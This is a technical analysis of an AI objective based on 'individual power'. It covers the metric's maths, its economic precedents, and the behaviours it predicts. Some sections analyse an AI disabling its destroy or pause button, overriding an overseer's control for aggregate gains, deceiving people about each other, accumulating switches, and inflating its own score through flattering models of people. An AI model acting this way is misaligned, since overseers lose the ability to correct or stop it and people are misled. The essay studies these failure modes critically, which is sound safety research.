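For an optimal agent, the average is $k/(k+1)$, which never stops rising as the menu grows. Individual power rises and then falls. To find the peak, write it as

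$$I=\log_2 k+\zeta\beta\log_2 e-\zeta\log_2\left(e^\beta+k-1\right)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives $1/k=\zeta/(e^\beta+k-1)$, so $\zeta k = e^\beta + k - 1$ and

$$k=\frac{e^\beta-1}{\zeta-1}$$

For $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is about 19.

The average payoff also falls on long menus once it allows for mistakes, so counting goals isn't what causes the drop. The average payoff peaks at about seven options. Counting goals moves the peak to 19, where the person gets the wrong thing almost half the time. A more capable person wouldn't get what she wants more often, because the recommended menu grows with her ability. At $\beta = 5$ the best menu has about 147 options, and she still gets what she wants only half the time.

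An overseer might also lose controls without her score falling. When someone who never makes mistakes goes from a thousand options to ten, her individual power drops as sharply as channel capacity does. But if $\beta = 3$, the same loss raises her power from −1.4 bits to 2.3, because she can hardly ever find what she wants among a thousand options. The score also doesn't depend on which options remain. At the same $\beta$, an AI that cut her controls from 100 to 19 would raise her power from 1.51 to 2.40 bits even if it removed the off-switch. The formula does correctly give a higher score, 6.6 bits, if she instead keeps all 100 controls and gets a perfect way to search them.

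### Beside POWER and channel capacity

POWER averages over a distribution of goals, while individual power sums over a list of goals. For a fixed list, the sum is the average multiplied by the number of goals, so both rank situations the same way, and the list acts as a distribution that weights every goal equally. If $\zeta = 1$ and the person never makes mistakes, individual power is close to POWER for a distribution over yes-or-no goals, except that she earns nothing more after attaining a goal.

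Adding up her capabilities across goals and averaging them respond differently when the list of goals changes. Suppose she can attain two goals for certain, and the modeller adds two that she cannot attain. Her average capability falls from 1 to 0.5, but her individual power stays at 1 bit.

Yes-or-no goals also put every capability on a common scale, from 0 to 1. But the formula can't reflect how much a goal matters, so keeping her eyesight counts as much as wearing her blue shirt.

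*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also proves that, for a single choice, individual power is at least as large as channel-capacity empowerment if each final outcome is a separate goal, $\zeta = 1$, and the person always takes the best action for her goal. With the lamp switch that fails 10% of the time, for example, her capability is 0.9 for both "on" and "off", so her individual power is $\log_2 1.8$, or 0.85 bits, compared with a channel capacity of 0.53 bits.

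The proof gives a weaker lower bound for larger values of $\zeta$, because it subtracts $\zeta - 1$ times the uncertainty about the outcome that remains after her action is known. For the same lamp at $\zeta = 2$, the bound is 0.06 bits, and her individual power is 0.70.

The inequality can fail if she makes mistakes. The menu of 100 options has a capacity of 6.6 bits because each choice leads to a different outcome, but at $\beta = 3$ her individual power is only 4.1 bits, even with $\zeta = 1$. In the extreme case, the reversed switch, the capacity is 1 bit, but a person who trusts the switch attains neither goal, so the sum is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar inequalities hold for longer sequences of choices but haven't proved it.

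### What counts as one goal

Suppose an overseer can make an AI keep running, pause or shut down, each with certainty. These three goals give her 1.58 bits. If the AI disables pause and shutdown and always keeps running, her score correctly falls to 0 bits. Now suppose the modeller distinguishes 98 ways of running, which differ only in the color of a status light that she can set, so she has 100 goals and 6.64 bits. Disabling pause and shutdown leaves her with 98 goals and 6.61 bits, so her score barely changes even though she has lost both controls that matter.

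If the light changes color at random instead, including the color in the description lowers her score, even though she doesn't care about the color. She can still pause the AI or shut it down with certainty, but she has only a 1 in 98 chance of getting any particular color. With $\zeta = 2$, the 98 ways of running contribute a total of about 0.01 to the sum instead of 1, so her power is 1.01 bits instead of 1.58.

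Overlapping goals also inflate the measure. If "be in the kitchen" and "be indoors" are both on the list, a person locked in the kitchen attains both and so has 1 bit of power despite having no choice. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* suggests preventing this by choosing goals so that every possible course of events fulfills exactly one.

Heitzig and Potham recognize that a list of goals can split some goals into more variations than others. They suggest making every state a goal, so that no separate list is needed. However, the score would then depend, as POWER does, on how finely the model divides up the world, and they had warned in their earlier paper that single-state goals behave badly when somebody refines the model.

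Economists faced this problem decades earlier, when they tried to measure how much freedom a menu of options gives a person. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that counting the options, which they call the "naive principle", is the only way to rank menus that satisfies three plausible axioms. The first axiom is that all menus with a single option offer equal freedom, since none of them offers a choice. The second is that two options offer more freedom than either alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which one ranks higher.

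A menu with only a train offers as much freedom as a menu with only a blue car. Adding a red car to both keeps them equal. Repeating such steps shows that all menus of equal size offer equal freedom, and larger menus always offer more, so menus can be ranked by counting their options. Individual power ranks menus in the same way when a person can get every option for certain, because $\log_2 k$ rises with the number of options $k$.

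Pattanaik and Xu didn't think that two cars offered as much choice as a car and a train. Van Hees (2004) explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they saw their theorem as a sort of impossibility result. They suspected the third axiom, because a new option adds less when the menu already has something similar. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the result mainly to the first axiom. He shows that even if the other two are weakened, the only possible rules are counting all the options, counting them up to some maximum, or treating all menus alike. Heitzig and Potham's rule that labels don't matter plays a role similar to that of the first axiom.

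The economist Amartya Sen objected that counting options ignores preferences. In Foster's adaptation of his example, one menu has three options that are "great", "terrific" and "wonderful", and another has three that are "bad", "awful" and "dismal". Counting ranks the menus equally, and so does individual power, which is 1.58 bits for each.

Foster avoids this by considering a set of preferences a person might plausibly have. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference in the set. For someone who chooses perfectly, this test is the same as non-obstruction, with menus in place of "on" and "off". If the set includes every logically possible preference, one menu offers more freedom than another only when it contains all the other's options and more.

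POWER has an ancestor in the same literature. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an option from it later. Such a person may want to keep options open because she doesn't know what she will prefer. His formula for the value of a menu $A$, as Sadowski writes it, is

$$V(A)=\sum_s \pi(s)\max_{x\in A}u_s(x)$$

Here $s$ is a possible future taste, $\pi(s)$ is its weight, and $u_s(x)$ is how much she would value option $x$ with that taste. Like POWER, this is a weighted sum of the best she could do under each goal she might have.

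Kenneth Arrow later used a formula of this kind, with probabilities as the weights, to measure freedom. Foster shows that this measure can reduce to counting options. Suppose every ranking of $n$ options is equally likely, and an option's value is the number of options it beats or ties with, including itself. A menu of $k$ options is then worth $(n+1)\times k/(k+1)$ on average. Up to scale, this is the POWER of $k$ lasting outcomes with independent uniform rewards, so POWER is also a counting rule in that case.

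Pattanaik and Xu tried to repair the option-counting approach in 2000 by grouping similar options and counting the groups. Van Hees objects that this method ignores how much dissimilar options differ. If no two options on either menu are similar, a blue train and a red bus offer as much freedom under this method as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

Using degrees of difference to measure freedom quickly leads to contradictions. Suppose the possible options are trips to Greece of one, two, three or four weeks, and a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the nearest option already on the menu. A menu with only the one-week trip offers as much freedom as a menu with only the four-week trip. Adding the three-week trip to both adds more freedom to the first menu, and then adding the two-week trip adds the same amount to each. Trips of one, two and three weeks therefore offer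 more freedom than trips of two, three and four. But adding the two-week trip before the three-week trip reverses the ranking. Van Hees proves that measuring distance from the furthest option fails too, though he notes that other theories of diversity avoid the contradiction by making different assumptions.

Heitzig and Potham improve on the counting rule in one respect. Foster cites an objection that Pattanaik and Xu assume people control their choices completely, with no chance of getting an option by accident. Goal-attainment capability drops that assumption, but it doesn't settle which goals are distinct. Because a goal can be a large set of states, a modeller can treat all 98 colors of the status light as one goal, but somebody has to decide that the color doesn't matter. Heitzig and Potham hope that AIs can derive suitable goals from what language models have learned about people in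 general. That may work for status lights, because almost nobody cares about them, but it seems less reliable for an overseer with unusual concerns.

They also mention replacing the plain sum with an average over goals, weighted by what the AI learns about people. This would give less weight to trivial differences, but it would bring back the goal distribution and the difficulties of choosing one.

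### Errors in the model of the person

An AI that misjudges how people act will also misjudge their power. Suppose it believes a person has $\beta = 5$ when she has $\beta = 3$. It offers her 147 options, expects her to get what she wants half the time, and reports 5.2 bits of power. In fact she gets what she wants 12% of the time and has 1.1 bits, less than half of what 19 options would have given her. If it instead believes she has $\beta = 1$, it offers her only two options, which leaves her with 0.86 bits.

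Errors that inflate the AI's score are the most worrying, because changing the model can raise the score without helping anyone. If a person has 19 options, raising her assumed $\beta$ from 3 to 5 increases her reported power from 2.4 to 3.9 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn in both papers that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behavior. They ask for independent researchers to look for such failures. An obvious precaution is to train the model of people only on how well it predicts them, not on the AI's score. An auditor should also use a separate model, since otherwise the same mistake would make both the AI's choices and the audit look good.

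A model that predicts people's actions accurately may still misjudge their power. Heitzig and Potham avoid guessing people's goals because observers often can't identify them, but the same difficulty affects a model of how people act for each goal. Suppose a person presses the left button 95% of the time. She may usually want what the left button does, or she may usually want what the right button does and have misread the labels. Both explanations fit her presses, but she has far more power under the first. Researchers could tell volunteers what to aim for and record how often they succeed. That would work for buttons and menus, but a realistic test of whether someone would manage to shut down an AI she depends on is much harder to stage.

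The 2025 version also deliberately makes an unrealistic assumption about people, that they plan for the worst thing the AI could do without breaking a promise. Heitzig and Potham say they do this to give the AI a reason to make promises, "not for realism". Suppose a person can repair a machine herself with a 60% chance of success, or ask an AI that would always succeed but hasn't promised to help. The modelled person does the repair herself and has a capability of 0.6, while a real person who trusts the AI asks for help and has a capability close to 1. The assumption may help shape what an AI does, but it makes the score a worse measure of how much control a person has.

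## 2025 and 2026: what an AI that raises human power would do

Individual power is a score for one person at one moment. An AI that affects many people for years needs a single number as its objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* builds that number by combining the scores across people, then across time, then across possible futures.

### From one person to everyone

The power of everyone alive at a given moment is

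$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where $I_h$ is the individual power of person $h$. The number $\xi$ (xi) sets how strongly the measure protects the people with the least power. With $\xi = 1$, someone who can attain $k$ goals for certain adds $1/k$ to the sum, so the sum is large when anybody has very few goals. Two people with 2 bits each add 1/4 each, which gives a score of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has 0, they add 1/16 and 1, and the score is about −0.09, although the total number of bits is the same.

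With $\xi = 1$ and two people at 1 bit each, nothing the AI gives one of them can make up for taking the other's last bit. This protection weakens as the number of people grows. With three people at 1 bit each, the AI could take one person's last bit if it raised both of the others above 2 bits.

The AI may also concentrate a resource in one person's hands. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* gives an example in which the AI has one unit to share between two people, and a share of $m$ gives a person $m^2$ bits of power. The AI prefers the split with the lower sum of $2^{-\text{bits}}$ over the two people. An equal split gives each person 0.25 bits, for a sum of 1.68. Giving everything to one person gives that person 1 bit and the other 0, for a sum of 1.5, so the AI prefers it. The paper argues that bits more plausibly grow in proportion to money,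 in which case the AI would split the resource equally.

Every extra person lowers the score, because each one adds to the sum. This is harmless if the list of people is fixed, because anyone who dies stays on it with almost no power. But if the AI dropped the dead from its list, killing one of two people with 2 bits of power each would raise the score from 1 to 2. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics and with who counts as human in very large applications.

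The long-term score adds up the future:

$$L=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\left[K^{\rho}\right],\qquad K=\sum_{n\ge 0}\gamma_r^{n}\,2^{-\eta P_n}$$

Here $P_n$ is everyone's power $n$ steps from now, $K$ is the total penalty for one possible future, and $\gamma_r$ is the AI's discount factor. $\eta$ makes the AI avoid uneven power over time, and $\rho$ makes it avoid uncertainty. The AI tries to keep the expected total penalty low. If all the parameters except the discount factor are 1 and there is only one person, the penalty for each step is one divided by the number of goals she can attain. The penalty is 0.01 when she can attain a hundred goals and 1 when she can attain only one, so the AI works hardest to avoid long periods in which she can attain very few goals.

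Finally, the AI chooses actions by soft maximization. The probability of each action is proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q}$, where $Q$ is the expected long-term score after that action. At $\beta_r = 5$, an action that scores one bit higher than another is 32 times as likely.

### One principal or everybody

Corrigibility is defined relative to a particular principal, but this objective gives an overseer's control no extra weight, because one of its axioms is that only the distribution of power matters, not who holds it.

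Suppose an overseer and two million other people can each attain 1,024 goals, and $\xi = 1$. Leaving the overseer with a single goal adds about 1 to the sum. If this let each of the others attain one more goal, their gains would subtract about 1.9, so the AI would take away the overseer's control. With $\xi = 2$, each of the others would have to gain about 460 goals before the AI would do so. Because the aggregate can rise while the overseer's power disappears, her control should be judged by her individual power.

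The best argument for protecting everyone is that an AI that serves only one principal has no reason to avoid harming anyone else. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, so the rest of the team can't find anywhere to meet. A far more capable assistant could give its principal power over a company or a country. The safeguards Potham and Harms suggest against this are not part of the AI's goal.

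The case for a principal is that somebody should be able to overrule the AI when it is wrong. An AI that balances everyone's power settles their conflicts itself, using values of $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ that its designers chose beforehand. If those values or the list of goals are wrong, people can correct the AI only if it calculates that letting them do so serves its objective. Heitzig and Potham expect corrigibility to emerge from that objective, so people's ability to correct the AI depends largely on whether it does.

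They also suggest a compromise, in which the AI assists its current principal but takes only actions that aren't expected to reduce aggregate human power in the long run. This would rule out many of the worst ways of empowering one person. However, they warn that this constraint may be impossible to satisfy. For example, if a drought will reduce everyone's power whatever the AI does, no action is allowed. The AI would also have to know what everyone else can do, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

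### Asking for confirmation

Suppose a person wants the AI to do either A or B, and she gives the wrong order 10% of the time. The AI chooses a number $k$ and commits to acting once she has given the same order $k$ times in a row. If she gives a different order before then, they start again. Each order takes one step, and she discounts later success by $\gamma_h = 0.99$ per step.

Write $\epsilon$ for her error rate. She gets a round entirely right with probability $p_k=(1-\epsilon)^k$ and entirely wrong with probability $\epsilon^k$. Otherwise the round restarts, with probability $q_k=1-p_k-\epsilon^k$. Her capability for either goal is then

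$$C=\frac{\gamma_h^k\,p_k}{1-\gamma_h^k\,q_k}$$

This value is 0.891 for one order, 0.964 for two and 0.958 for three, so the AI asks for confirmation once. A second order reduces the chance of a round in which every order is wrong from 10% to 1%, while a third mostly adds delay. The 2025 paper recommends three orders with the same numbers because it leaves out the delay of the successful round.

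The result assumes that her mistakes are independent, but someone who has misread the labels will confirm the wrong order every time. If all her mistakes were of this kind, a second order would lower her capability from 0.891 to 0.882. Such misunderstandings are probably more dangerous for an overseer than the slips that confirmation catches.

The calculation also assumes that the AI cares only about her current power. If it cared about her later power too, it would ask more often, because waiting preserves a choice that an irreversible action would remove. Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to obey eventually, because she couldn't attain either goal if it didn't. In their model, it has to obey because it committed to obeying at the start.

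### Making commitments

Unlike an AI that maximized channel capacity, Heitzig and Potham's AI has a reason to tell people what it is going to do, because a person can plan better if she knows how it will react.

Suppose an AI can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the AI commits to doing A when she presses the first button and B when she presses the second, she can attain either goal for certain and has 1 bit of power. If it does A whatever she presses, she has 0 bits. If it responds to the buttons but doesn't tell her which is which, she has to guess and attains each goal half the time. This gives her −1 bit with $\zeta = 2$, the value Heitzig and Potham prefer for the exponent that favors reliable control. When there are more goals than buttons, the AI would look for a set of behaviors that together cover her goals as well as possible, and assign one to each button.

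Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that committing is at least as good as staying silent. Their proof assumes a single, perfectly rational person who thinks the AI might do anything it hasn't ruled out, and whose goals don't depend on whether it commits. The AI must always choose the top-scoring action and be able to bind itself to any policy. If it commits to exactly what it would have done anyway, its behavior stays the same, but she now knows what to expect and can plan at least as well as before.

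They also state that no other commitment would be better, but this seems wrong. If she presses unlabelled buttons at random, an uncommitted AI does best to ignore them and always do A. Committing to always do A leaves her with 0 bits, while labelling the buttons gives her 1. The proof compares her plans under the AI's original policy and doesn't account for how much better a different policy could work once she knows about it. The practical conclusion still holds, since the AI still has a reason to make some commitment.

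An AI's binding promise to obey the stop button is very valuable to an overseer, but the value of a binding promise depends on the policy it commits the AI to. If the AI binds itself to a policy that ignores later orders, the overseer can predict its behavior perfectly but can't correct it.

### Pausing and destroying the AI

The AI can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Heitzig and Potham conclude that it will usually leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button.

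In the model, a person can attain $y$ goals while the AI is running and only $x$ without its help. Each working button adds one more goal. At every step she has the AI paused with probability $p$, and she destroys it with probability $q$ if she can. She can undo a pause but not destruction.

Let $y = 100$, $x = 90$ and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, and suppose $p$ and $q$ are both 1%. With $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ all equal to 1, the expected total costs are:

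| Working buttons | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.000 |
| Pause only | 0.991 |
| Pause and destroy | 1.046 |

The pause button lowers the penalty for each step from 1/100 to 1/101 while the AI is running, but raises it to 1/91 while the AI is paused. The overseer rarely pauses it, so the button is worth having. The destroy button lowers the penalty slightly more at first, but once she uses it, she has 90 goals and no buttons from then on. The AI adds up the penalties for all those later steps and decides that the extra option isn't worth the risk. It would enable the destroy button only if it thought the chance of her using it was below about 0.08% per step.

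So the AI removes the destroy button to protect her future power, not itself. This is little comfort to an overseer. The AI disables the button because it predicts she will press it, whereas under Harms's score it would wait for its principal's decision even when it could predict her choice.

The same can happen to the pause button. With these numbers, the AI disables the button if it expects her to keep it paused more than about 9% of the time. If she could attain only 50 goals without its help, the limit would be about 1%. The more useful the AI thinks it is, the less pausing it allows, and it may overestimate its usefulness.

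How strongly the AI objects to pausing also depends on how goals are counted. The 2026 appendix describes $x$ and $y$ as bits, but its formulas use them as numbers of goals, so each button adds one goal to a total of about a hundred. If each button added one bit instead, it would double the number of goals, because she could combine every other goal with a choice about the button. In this example, the AI would then leave the pause button working however often she used it, but it would still disable the destroy button unless the chance of her using it was below about 0.4% per step.

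A deeper problem is that the model assumes the AI always helps, while people want a destroy button mainly in case the AI turns out to be harmful. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI should assume a small chance of becoming corrupted. This could help, since a working destroy button would protect people from a corrupted AI, but they don't work out how the assumption would affect the buttons.

### False beliefs, spare switches and dangerous pills

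Other predictions about the AI's behavior are based on examples and informal argument. Some of the predicted behaviors are attractive, and others are more troubling. Among the attractive ones, the AI would probably follow useful social norms, such as driving on the usual side of the road, because people plan around them.

The AI might deceive people about each other, because doing so can raise the aggregate. Suppose two people can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each attains her goal with probability 3/4. If only one defects, she is certain to attain hers and the other has a 1/3 chance. If both defect, each has a 1/6 chance. People with correct beliefs about each other end up with one cooperating and one defecting. But if the AI convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, this raises the aggregate by about 1.5 bits.

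Heitzig and Potham reply that such effects occur only when they increase human power as the metric measures it, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. This assumes the metric captures what matters, and people may reasonably object to being deceived even when the deception helps them get what they want. A more promising suggestion is to penalize the AI for any gap between what people believe about each other's behavior and what its own model predicts. This would discourage the lie in the example but wouldn't cover false beliefs about the AI itself.

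The AI might also gain more power than it gives. In one of the 2025 examples, it opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The AI hands over the readable ones and keeps the rest, because handing over switches people can't use would delay the next box. If each box held ten switches and four were readable, after five boxes people would have 20 switches and the AI would have 30. At first the AI has no reason to use its switches, but it would if flipping them were the only way to reach the next box.

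Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether an AI gaining power is a problem as long as human power grows too. It probably is a problem for an overseer, because her score is based on the assumption that the AI will keep behaving as predicted. If it doesn't, the switches it has collected determine how much damage it could do.

The third example concerns a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. She can attain 100 goals while awake but only one in a coma, so having the pill gives her at most one extra goal. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the AI gives it to her only if it thinks the chance of her taking it is below about one in a million per step. It would be even more reluctant to give someone the means to harm others, because it is averse to inequality.

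The same reasoning applies to the coma pill and the destroy button, though few people would object to withholding the pill. The AI will provide an irreversible option only to people who are unlikely to choose it. This protects a person's ability to choose in the future, sometimes by preventing the choice they want to make now.

### A robot, a key and a locked door

For small problems without loops, the AI can compute all these quantities exactly by working backwards from the final states. For larger ones, the 2025 paper proposes that the AI learn in two phases. It first learns how each person would behave for each possible goal, then freezes that model and learns its own policy together with its estimates of human power. Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to settle reliably but are less sure about the second, because changing the AI's policy changes people's power, which changes what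 the AI should do.

They tested the method in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from her goal, and she couldn't open it. The robot didn't know where she wanted to go and treated every open cell as a possible goal. Its reward depended only on her power, with $\zeta = 2$, $\xi = 1$, $\eta = 1.1$ and $\beta_r = 5$.

In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. If it had stayed in the doorway, she would have been trapped. The training did not reward any of the individual steps, although it used bonuses to encourage exploration.

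This shows that the objective can produce useful help without guessing a person's goal. But the results cover only one map and one person, so there was no inequality to manage, and the robot had no pause button to disable. Heitzig and Potham did not compare the robot with any other kind of assistant. They describe a version with neural networks but report no results for it, and they call for tests with real people.

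The 2026 paper announces a companion paper on estimating the measures in large worlds and testing the approach, but the companion doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026. In November, Heitzig and two co-authors said they do not claim that individual power is a safe objective by itself. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also announced a manuscript on how an AI that maximizes goal attainment could manipulate its own list of goals.

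Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) made progress on a related problem, training agents to increase their own power. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, they treat an agent's empowerment as the number of skills it can carry out from its current state. This let them train agents in larger environments, and one learned to build a house in the game Crafter. Training an agent to increase a person's power would also require a model of how that person behaves.

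### How much soft maximization protects

Heitzig and Potham chose soft maximization partly because their metric will almost certainly leave out some aspect of power, and an AI that fully maximized the metric might push that aspect to an extreme. An AI that picks the top-scoring action less consistently should do less damage.

Soft maximization helps only if the AI's errors are small. Suppose an AI that underestimates how often a person makes mistakes has to offer her either 19 options or 147. It believes the longer menu would give her 1.3 bits more, when it would really give her 1.3 bits less. At $\beta_r = 5$, it is about 90 times as likely to choose the longer menu as the shorter one. At $\beta_r = 1$, it is only about 2.5 times as likely, but if its beliefs were correct, its preference for the better menu would be weakened just as much.

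It also makes the AI's behavior depend on how many actions the modeller lists. At $\beta_r = 5$, if one action is best and 100 others each score one bit lower, the AI takes the best action only 24% of the time. Splitting a bad action into many near-identical versions makes the AI more likely to do something bad, much as duplicate goals inflate individual power.

Randomness becomes dangerous when a single mistake is irreversible. Suppose an AI can permanently leave a person able to achieve either 100 goals or only one. At $\beta_r = 5$, the AI is about ten billion times less likely to choose the second action than the first. At $\beta_r = 1$, it is only a hundred times less likely to do so, and if it faced the choice a hundred times, it would probably choose the disastrous action at least once. Lower values of $\beta_r$ protect more against errors in the metric, but they also make such accidents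 more likely.

Heitzig and Potham noticed this problem in the example with the boxes. If some switches destroy the world, an AI that sometimes acts at random will eventually flip one, so it should stop opening boxes once they contain too many. But the same randomness may lead it to open another box anyway. They suggest that the AI evaluate its plans with a low $\beta_r$, as if it were going to be clumsy, and then act with a higher one. The AI would then avoid situations where a slip could be catastrophic and would slip less often, but the higher $\beta_r$ would also make it follow any mistakes in the metric more closely.
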